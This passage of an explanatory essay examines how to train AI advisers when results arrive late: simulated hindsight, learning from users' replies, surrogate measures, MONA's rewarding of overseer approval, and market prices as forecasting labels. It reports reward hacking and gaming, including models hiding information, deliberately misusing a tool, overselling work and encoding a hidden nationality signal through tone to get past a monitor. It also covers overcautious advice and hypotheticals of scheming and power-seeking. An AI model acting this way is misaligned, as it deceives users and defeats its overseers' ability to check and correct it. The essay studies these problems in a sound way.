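Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave each a requirement for an item, and let them question a chatbot before deciding whether to buy it. Afterwards, the researchers told buyers whether the item met the requirement and asked whether they would keep it.

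| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice, though the purchases were imaginary and the consequences came within minutes.

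The result bears on Sutton's view. No customer had to buy a television for the training to work, and even training on outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model raised utility from clearly negative to positive. But the chatbot didn't have to learn anything about televisions, because it had the table of features throughout. Training changed whether it reported those features honestly. The table can also settle whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such table exists for whether a warehouse in a new market will pay for itself.

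### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model do limited harm because the chatbot can't influence them, so training doesn't teach it to cause them. This holds as long as the mistakes don't reverse the sign of the reward. If the television has a 20% chance of meeting the requirement and the world model estimates 40%, the purchase has an expected reward of −0.20 in the simulation, and training still discourages it. If the world model estimates 60%, the expected reward is +0.20, and training encourages the chatbot to sell a television that usually won't meet the requirement.

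A model that learned about business from market-entry memos could easily make the second kind of mistake. In the earlier example, nine memos in ten predicted a profit and four ventures in ten made one. If a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, entering a market is worth −0.2 on average, but a world model that matched the memos' predictions would value it at +0.8, and running more simulations wouldn't correct the error.

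Even a correct simulation can leave out information needed to judge the advice. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at 950 and 770 dollars, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, so nothing in the outcome showed that the chatbot had concealed a cheaper option. Showing the customer every option's features would have exposed this. The equivalent for the café owner would be knowing how the branch she didn't open would have done.

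Simulated consequences also depend on a simulated person. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on a task didn't predict how well it wrote the user's next message, so a model that solves problems better won't necessarily simulate a customer better. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 human participants. It preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten shopping scenarios and made the same purchasing decisions in 95% of cases. This is good evidence that it can simulate choices with a clear requirement and a price, but much weaker evidence that it can simulate a decision about someone's career.

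One way to rely less on simulation is to use real events that the user's decision couldn't have changed. In *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated investment advisers using simulated investors, adjusted to match the overall behaviour of 7,199 real ones. The simulated investors traded about 2,000 Chinese funds at their actual returns from February 2021 to January 2026. Each went through the same market with and without the adviser, and any difference was attributed to the adviser. Accurate, personalised answers that followed the rules didn't necessarily produce proportionally better results for the investor. The design suits small investors because their trades don't move prices. It is less suited to a company's decision about whether to enter a market, because if the company stayed out, there is no record of how competitors would have responded.

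*CivWorldBench* (2026) gives an example of harmful caution. Language models predicted how a strategy game would develop and advised a player. One model saved two cities by correcting the player's assessment of a risk and directing the remaining gold to a single defender. Another recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which slowed the player's research. An adviser trained on that model's simulations could have learned to recommend the defences too.

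### Learning from what users say next

Deployed assistants already receive some real feedback from users' next messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% repeated or refined an earlier request while giving some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Users can quickly report that code doesn't run or that an answer ignores an instruction, but very few of these messages could include the outcome of a business decision, since a conversation averaged two and a half turns.

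Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message without turning it into a rating. They show the model the user's reply $o$ as well as the original conversation $x$, and compare how likely it now finds each token $y_i$ of its own answer:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Suppose a user asks for "yes" or "no" only, the model answers "yes" but adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the explanation's first token from 80% to 10%, that token gets a score of log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes it less likely. The "yes" before it can keep its credit, so this method also helps with credit assignment.

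Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations. All four improved on a general test of answer quality. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Using the complaints usually helped on a set of 80 short questions, but on longer and more complex requests it worked worse than letting the stronger model answer without seeing the complaint. Some users also praised a model for giving harmful answers it should have refused, so higher user satisfaction doesn't always mean better advice.

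*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for advice. Kongsilp had small models attempt 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that relied only on how a simulated user reacted to each attempt. The best version of this judge worked well for two weeks when users were shopping and knew whether they had received the right item. During that time, most models trained with it performed about as well as those trained on true outcomes, but they did worse later.

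In a customer-service setting, the users saw the conversation but not whether the company's records had changed. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Better interpretation can't fix this, because customers can't react to what they don't know. Similarly, when the café owner thanks a chatbot for its advice on the day she receives it, she doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

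Training on failures seriously harmed the models. Across 97 two-week runs, models performed worse the more failures their training examples included, with a rank correlation of −0.81. An earlier judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from these false successes on the first night.

Programming offers a better signal because it is clear whether code stays in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding assistant on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

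The assistant also learned to avoid bad results without doing better work. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model used a software tool incorrectly, so the model began to misuse the tool deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. A model that gives business advice could similarly avoid bad results by recommending further study whenever a decision looked difficult.

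### Early signs in place of late results

Users usually respond to Cursor's edits within an hour. When the results of advice take years to appear, a developer could reward an adviser for an early sign of them, such as the number of customers in a café's first month. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the strong assumptions needed for a surrogate to stand in for the final result. Once we know the surrogate and the circumstances before the advice, knowing which advice the owner received must not help us predict the eventual profit. The relationship between surrogate and profit must also be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Both assumptions could fail if the adviser fills the café by recommending half-price coffee, because a full room would no longer predict the same profit.

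Online companies have the most experience with this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm later. In 95% of 200 experiments, Netflix would have made the same decision about whether to adopt a change after two weeks as after two months.

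The exceptions mostly involve the quality of what people see, which is worrying for chatbots. When Facebook switched off some of its protections against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's within three months. An agreeable but misleading adviser might follow the Facebook pattern, with people enjoying its answers at first and leaving once they learn to distrust them.

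Optimising a surrogate can also stop it from predicting the long-term outcome. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people who use its service on day 7 tend to be there on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will use the service on day 7, but not necessarily on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few can show whether a surrogate works. This suggests training an adviser mostly on early signs, but following some users for years to check whether those signs predict later results.

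### Grading the memo months later

A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate when it is written may be much easier to evaluate six months later, when some of its predictions have come true or failed and later decisions have tested its reasoning. One proposal is for developers to keep such memos and grade them then. Developers already get some late feedback through complaints and follow-up questions, and an assistant could collect more by offering to check back after six weeks and ask what worked.

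The market-entry memo would suit this kind of training fairly well, because a grader could score its claims about competitors, costs and sales separately as the results come in, instead of judging the whole memo by the eventual profit or loss. That would ease the credit problem, and some grades would come early, since the warehouse cost would be known long before the sales. But if a company follows a memo's advice to stay out of a market, there are few results to grade, even if the advice was good.

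Collecting enough cases is also difficult. A company that considers ten ventures a year would need decades to collect the 200 cases per version in the middle row of the earlier table. A chatbot provider with millions of users could collect them much faster, but would be comparing cafés with software firms. The model would also have changed before the results arrived. At Cursor's fastest pace, a result that arrives after six months would concern a version about 870 updates old, and Jackson and colleagues say that learning from an older version's answers is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. Experts may still disagree after two years on some questions, such as whether a research programme in AI safety is conceptually sound.

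Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a more serious concern in his 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He reports that the models he uses often oversell incomplete work, and that their ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to make it good, especially where checking is difficult. Checking the results later would catch some of this, but he warns that models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer periods, including by tampering with whatever will later be used to determine their reward. A model graded on a company's sales six months after giving advice could recommend bringing next year's orders forward, and one with access to the company's accounts could change the figures.

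## The view that overseers should reward foresight, not results

An adviser can raise six-month sales by bringing next year's orders forward, without lying or altering the accounts, but the company's sales will suffer the following year. Some safety researchers therefore think developers should avoid training a model on the results it achieves, even when they could collect those results.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem reward hacking, which is the usual term. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Some hacks need only one action, such as flattering a user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would have earned the reward without the others. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each action can look harmless, and an early action can weaken the checks on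 a later one.

Rewarding an AI for distant results can also encourage it to gather money and influence, which help with almost any goal. Steven Byrnes, an RL safety researcher, gives a hypothetical example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An AI rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results five years from now could earn more reward by making copies of itself to earn or steal money, which could pay for tutors or a bribe to the examiner.

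### Approval in place of results

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL adjusts each action to raise the total of present and later rewards,

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds an overseer's estimate, $a_i$, of how useful the action will be later:

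$$r_i + a_i.$$

The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer in advance. In a companion blog post to *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow the overseer to spend thousands of hours on research, run a prediction market or listen to the model's own explanation, but not to check what the action led to.

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Stuhlmüller and Byun credit in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Grading each step isn't enough, because ordinary RL still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

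In one experiment, the researchers generated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to ignore nationality. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the rewrite. The model then saw only the rewritten version when it accepted or rejected the applicant.

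With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

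Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and the monitor misses the signal. Ordinary RL credits a summary containing the signal with the full point from the decision that follows, and an honest summary with 0.7 points on average. MONA gives both summaries the same reward, because neither triggers a penalty, so training does not favour the signal even though the overseer never detects it.

MONA gave up 30 percentage points of accuracy here, as its designers intended. It would also have given up accuracy if the pattern had been useful and acceptable but unknown to the overseer. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary RL, the model wrote correct but very easy tests and then bad code. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Whether MONA lowers performance therefore depends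 on how well the reward matches what people want.

MONA's drawback is clearest when the reward is exactly right. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and fix. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. The overselling that Greenblatt complains of often takes only one message, so a model trained with MONA could still learn it.

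### How results can return through the overseer

An overseer who wants better estimates might simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case and using the copy's result as the approval. The hidden signal came back, as the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. It did so even though it no longer gained anything from its own later decisions.

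Farquhar and colleagues warn about simulated hindsight, including the kind Liang and colleagues used to train shopping assistants. That method worked for single conversations, but Farquhar and colleagues worry that in longer tasks a model could arrange for the simulation itself to end well. They would prefer to keep rewarding foresight and address flattery in other ways.

A prediction market can fail in a similar way. Traders might spot the nationality signal, correctly predict a good loan decision and bid up the price without saying why. The overseer would then approve the summary because of a trick that only the traders had noticed. The overseer therefore needs to know what would cause the reward, as well as having an accurate forecast of it.

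### Who has to predict the long run?

Critics of myopic training object that it moves the hardest part of the job from the model to the overseer. Suppose a model sends an email to a possible business partner. In ordinary RL, the supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding the model. A MONA overseer has to decide immediately whether sending the email was a good idea.

Defenders reply that somebody has to predict the long-run effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to grade one action. Leaving the prediction to the model means trusting it to pursue what people consider good, and nobody knows how to ensure that it will. This argument is persuasive for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, but much weaker for the market-entry memo. The company will know the warehouse cost within months, so the case for rewarding foresight there has to be based on safety.

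One compromise is to let the overseer watch the whole sequence of actions before grading each one. Critics point out that this brings back the original problem. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking the project has succeeded, the overseer will approve all ten, much as ordinary RL would have rewarded them. Shah, one of MONA's developers, suggests in the discussion of the blog post showing the overseer of a computer-using assistant only the immediate effect of each action. The overseer would then notice a click on the wrong link but would not see whether a business plan worked.

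Defenders also argue that small mistakes in approval do less harm than small mistakes in a long-run reward. In a well-known example, a boat-racing program earned points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets. A person approving each move would have objected to the circles. Critics answer that a person handing out the rewards would have objected too, and that an overseer who approves whatever increases sales will approve of gaining power if that increases sales. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can recognise a good action without predicting its consequences.

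They agree that training a model on immediate approval doesn't stop it from thinking about the future. A model may need to predict distant effects to work out what its overseer will approve, and it could come to care about those effects.

### The overseer's judgment sets the limit

A model trained on approval can do better than its overseer could alone, because recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. But it can't learn to prefer good plans that the overseer consistently marks down. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a model proposes several plans whose real values follow a bell curve, and the overseer picks the one that looks best. If the overseer's estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with the real values, and both follow a joint bell curve, the chosen plan is worth on average

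$$\rho \times m_n$$

standard deviations more than a typical plan. Here $m_n$ is the average height of the largest of $n$ random draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Overseer's correlation with real value | Gain from choosing among 10 plans | Gain from choosing among 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

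The middle two correlations are for Goldberg's typical psychologist and the best weighted sum fitted to known diagnoses. Moving from the first to the second helps as much as generating ten times as many plans. The real gain will be smaller than this if the model learns what its overseer tends to overrate.

So MONA doesn't remove the need for outcomes. An overseer like a neonatal nurse has learned from thousands of earlier cases, and a model trained on their approval can absorb those lessons. An overseer like one of Tetlock's political experts has much less to offer, however long they study each plan, but they could consult a model that has practised on forecasts whose outcomes are known. This fits MONA's rule because those outcomes come from other people's past decisions, not from the actions awaiting approval.

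The only 2026 experiment of this kind is a small one, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). It replaced the perfect overseer in another of the original tests with one that had learned from examples. In this test, a program moves boxes around a four-by-four grid and should push one into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera with one box and then scoring twice. Heath's overseer used two simple statistical models, one to estimate the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it would lead to cheating. The reward was the first probability minus the second.

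| Training | Cheated | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original study. The last comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. A program that fails at almost everything hardly has a chance to cheat, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate may just as well be due to the short training rather than the overseer. Heath notes both problems. Nobody has yet shown that a learned overseer can keep MONA's safety and most of its usefulness, even on a small grid.

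In the original version of this test, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to a perfect overseer's estimates. The program could still do the task without cheating, but when the errors were large, it had to take reward from the next few steps into account. When it took too many steps into account, it cheated again. Random errors are easier to cope with than a consistent bias, though.

### Byrnes's criticism of both approaches

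Silver and Sutton propose that users guide the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might reward an AI for changes in heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust that mixture when the user says they are unhappy. Byrnes replies that every version of the reward can be gamed. The AI could strap the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also depends on the user's feedback, the AI could pressure the user into giving good feedback.

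Developers now deal with such behaviour by switching a system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make money, until a system can plan well enough to foresee the intervention, when it would behave well while anyone was watching. He argues more generally in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, the learner can't distinguish being punished for stealing from being punished for getting caught.

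In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that an AI aiming at human well-being would notice people's distress and change course long before it did anything catastrophic, though he adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers. The Decoder reports that Silver and Sutton also say agents could learn to recognise unintended effects, and that slow real-world steps such as medical trials would hold back reckless progress. These safeguards would help with mistakes that an AI has no reason to hide, but they don't address Byrnes's case, in which the AI gains by hiding them. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also questioned whether people need strict control over the goals of AI at all.

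Another possible defence is that rewards cover a limited period, so training would favour seizing power only if doing so increased reward within that period. This gives some reassurance about a model graded after an hour, but less about one graded after a year. The period also doesn't firmly limit how far ahead a model might plan, since a ten-year-old can plan a career that will last three times as long as they have lived.

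Byrnes doesn't accept MONA as the solution either. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, first published in 2023, he grants that MONA avoids rewarding a model for small, unnoticed grabs for power, but he thinks it would make a highly capable AI far less useful. For example, an AI designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier how it tempers its steel. An overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell this question from many similar ones that would achieve nothing. The AI might also claim to be uncertain about something it already knows, because asking makes it look diligent.

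Shah expects a MONA assistant to be somewhat inefficient at ordinary computer tasks but still useful, and takes no position on how it would compare with one trained on results. Some evidence suggests that grading steps can even improve results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step produced better mathematics than feedback on final answers, even when performance was measured by final answers. But Byrnes's objection is stronger for judgment than for mathematics, because a grader can check whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, while whether to email the bolt supplier depends on months of design work.

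### Accurate forecasts and achieved results

Much of the safety case for rewarding foresight rather than results concerns models that can increase their reward by changing the world. A model forecasting last October's election can't do this, because the result is already fixed. Training on resolved questions therefore largely avoids this objection, although the model could still search for leaked answers or develop goals its developers didn't intend.

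A forecaster that can affect a future event can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. Even an honest forecast of an event with probability $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, where lower is better. For a café with a 60% chance of surviving the year, that is 0.24. If the forecaster can reduce the chance of survival to 5%, and forecasts 5%, its expected score improves to about 0.05. Raising the chance to 95%, and forecasting 95%, would earn the same expected score. The rule rewards predictability whether or not the café survives, so a forecaster with influence over the owner could gain by ruining the café.

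This suggests training a forecaster on events it can't influence and letting an overseer use its forecasts to approve or reject another model's plans. That separation is easily lost if the company keeps retraining the forecaster on the results of approved plans, which its forecasts do influence. The forecaster will then learn that bringing orders forward reliably raises six-month sales. An overseer who asks for a forecast of those sales, but not of the following year's, will approve plans that do this.

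## Can crowd beliefs or consistency replace outcomes?

Training a forecaster requires a label, an answer to compare each forecast with. In most of the training described so far, the label was the actual outcome. But a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, so some researchers prefer a well-informed belief, such as a market price. Others check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, which requires no outside answer.

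Amit Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, makes the most direct case for using prices in place of outcomes. It starts with the example of a die roll, where the right forecast for a six is one in six, but the label is 1 if a six comes up and 0 if it doesn't. So a model that gives the right forecast never gets the full reward, and on any single roll some worse forecast gets more.

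### Turning arithmetic into coin flips

Levy measured the damage using questions with known probabilities. These were school arithmetic word problems with answers between 25 and 75, and Levy treated each answer as a percentage. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in three ways and then checked how often it gave the original answer.

| Training | Label when the answer is 40 | Correct answers |
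|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40 | 75% |
| Randomized | 100 with 40% probability, otherwise 0 | about 65% |
| Format only | None (the model earns reward only for a properly formatted answer) | about 67.5% |

The randomized results depended heavily on luck. In two runs with different coin flips, the model finished close to the regular version in one and close to the format-only version in the other. Levy then repeated the training several times and found a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

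Levy's results clearly show that models learn less from noisy labels than from exact ones, since the ten-point gap is four standard deviations. They are weak evidence that noisy labels usually do active harm, as Levy concludes, because the randomized model trails the format-only model by only one standard deviation and the format-only figure appears to come from a single run.

The test was also severe, because its labels were harder to learn from than many real events. Suppose the answer is 40, and compare a model that solves the problem with one that always answers 50. The first model's squared error is lower by 0.09 when the flip gives 0, but higher by 0.11 when it gives 100, which happens four times in ten. Solving the problem therefore reduces the error by only 0.01 on average, while with the exact label it would do so every time. For an event with a 5% chance, a forecast of 5% beats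 a forecast of 50% by about 0.20 on average.

The algorithm may have caused some of the trouble. Levy used standard GRPO, which pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%. In a note added on 25 October 2026, Levy regrets this choice and says it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. Bereket and Leskovec found that models trained on single outcomes with two other RL methods, PPO and RLOO, made well-calibrated forecasts, so the noise doesn't have to ruin training.

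### Training on market prices

For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the most trading on Polymarket and gave the models a short summary of relevant news for each. If the current price implied a probability $m$ and the model said $p$, its reward was

$$m \log p + (1-m)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p = m$. The last 128 questions served as the test, and the models forecast them before training on them. The table gives the average of this score, with two training runs for each size of Qwen model.

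| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Claude scored only slightly better than a model that always answers 50%, which would score −0.69 whatever the prices were (with natural logarithms, the usual choice). The small models started far below that score.

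Larger models did no better after training, which Levy attributes to the short summaries. When Levy supplied longer ones, Claude improved much more than the small models did. A few summaries revealed the market price, but only four of the 512 short ones did. Even if all four were in the test set, they could change an average score by at most 0.16, which is less than Claude's deficit. Claude was also given the same summaries.

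Levy had also tried training on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, but those models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy concludes that models learn better from prices than from resolved outcomes, and that using probabilities as labels speeds up training by orders of magnitude.

The comparison can't support such a strong claim because more than the label changed. The resolved questions came from different sites, and the models had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of reading a news summary. Other researchers have since trained models successfully on outcomes. Ye and colleagues improved their model's Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528 on a separate benchmark, FutureX, in addition to the gains on their own archive. Turtel and colleagues tried five scoring rules as rewards, and all five improved the Brier score on 965 later questions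 by more than chance would easily explain.

A bigger problem is that Levy scored the price-trained models by how closely they matched the price, which measures agreement with the crowd. A model that reproduced every mistake in the market would have earned the best possible score. The thesis doesn't report how the forecasts compared with what happened.

Market prices also depend on outcomes. A Polymarket share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a trader who pays 40 cents for an event with a 30% chance loses 10 cents on average. Traders who keep making that mistake run out of money, and others profit by correcting the price. A model trained on prices therefore learns from consequences indirectly.

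A market price is practically the outcome when it is collected after traders know the answer, as in one of Levy's examples. The question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025, but Levy collected the price in October, when it stood at 0.6%. (The trained model's forecast was 100%, because its news summary had the facts wrong.)

### One outcome against one price

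Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%. If the label is the outcome, it will be 0 or 1, and its squared distance from the truth averages

$$0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21.$$

If an event's true probability is 30%, a market price of 30% would be a perfect label. Even if traders are too optimistic and the price is 40%, the squared error is only 0.01, so the biased price is still a far better label than a single outcome.

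That changes when there are many similar events. Averaging the outcomes of $n$ independent events reduces their squared error to $0.21/n$, but averaging traders' prices doesn't remove a mistake they make every time.

| Number of similar events | Squared error of the average outcome | Squared error of the average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.01 |

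Outcomes become the better label after 21 events. The number would be 84 with a bias of five points and six with a bias of twenty. If traders overestimate the chances of some events and underestimate the chances of others, the errors partly cancel, as experts' random errors do.

A model that learns the 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for one that predicts the true 30%. The difference is small, but it can reverse a decision. A buyer who relied on the first model would pay 35 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and would lose 5 cents on average, while a buyer who relied on the second would refuse the ticket.

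Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more elaborate simulation in which prices also contain random errors. They recommend using prices as labels for rare kinds of events and outcomes for common ones. In some of their simulations, the best label was a price from partway between the forecast and the outcome. For a December question about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, that might be February's price, which reflects a test held since December but not the luck of the final launch.

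They also warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market, and suggest combining the two labels. Halawi and colleagues had already done so when selecting reasoning for their model to imitate. If the market probability was 60% and the event happened, they accepted forecasts from 60% to 75%.

Xu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. They add that a price may reflect thin trading or traders copying one another, as well as information about the event.

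### Combining prices with outcomes

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) combined both labels to train GPT-4o to predict whether announced company takeovers would go through, and scored the forecasts on what happened. Share prices imply a probability that a deal will go through. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share, and the shares would fall to $30 without the deal. If they trade at $46, investors are behaving as though the deal has an 80% chance.

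At the announcement, the label was a weighted average of the market's probability a week later (30%) and the outcome (70%). The market's weight shrank to zero as the deal approached its end. Jajal and colleagues scored predictions on 404 later deals with a version of the Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal weight.

| Forecaster | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model trained on both labels | 0.151 |
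| Same method without market probabilities in the label | 0.181 |
| Market's implied probability, recalibrated on past deals | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o before this training | 0.201 |
| Market's implied probability | 0.229 |

Market prices therefore improved the training, even though the trained model beat the market. Outcomes also improved it, as did reports that another model wrote with hindsight about which evidence mattered. Without those reports, the score was 0.183.

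The market's poor result seems to reflect biased prices, but part of it may come from how the forecasts were scored. About 84% of the deals were completed. A forecaster who honestly gave every deal an 84% chance would score about 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The implied probability also depends on an estimate of how far the shares would fall if the deal failed, and an error in that estimate would make the market look biased even if investors were right.

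How much people disagree can also help. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) used 7,824 resolved questions to train a small model to correct other models' forecasts. Outcomes alone could train it to forecast 60%, but not to distinguish a firm 60% from a vague guess, because both get the same score. The researchers therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts, or the market price's movement over time where individual forecasts weren't available. This consistently made it better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

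A model trained on very few outcomes may learn less than the market price already reflects. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained several models on 84 resolved markets, and none beat the latest price on the Brier or log score, though the test covered only 18 markets.

A more basic limitation of prices is that most decisions have no market. Nobody trades on whether a café's second branch will survive, or on the sales forecast in a market-entry memo. For such questions, Lee and colleagues suggest using as the label a forecast the model makes later, after seeing more of what happened. This could work even for questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching, but the label would then be only as good as the model's later judgment.

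### Checking forecasts against each other

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives both Democrats and Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. Someone could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how badly a model's forecasts contradict one another.

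They applied ten checks to eight language models, most of them with and without written reasoning, and compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions made from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
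| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The third check may work best partly because it is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the first two but fails the third, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half. Some of the correlation also reflects general ability, since models that did better on a test of academic knowledge also tended to forecast better. Their error rates on that test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

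Consistency checks are still useful where outcomes are years away, because a developer can run them today. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, then a strong reasoning model, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by reducing contradictions between them. Their system asked the model related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the system used, but not reliably on others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

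A little algebra suggests why. Suppose a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to $1+e$, and we subtract $e/2$ from each. Whatever happens, the average squared error of the two forecasts falls by exactly

$$\frac{e^2}{4}.$$

The correction can never hurt, but a contradiction of ten percentage points is worth only 0.0025 on the Brier score.

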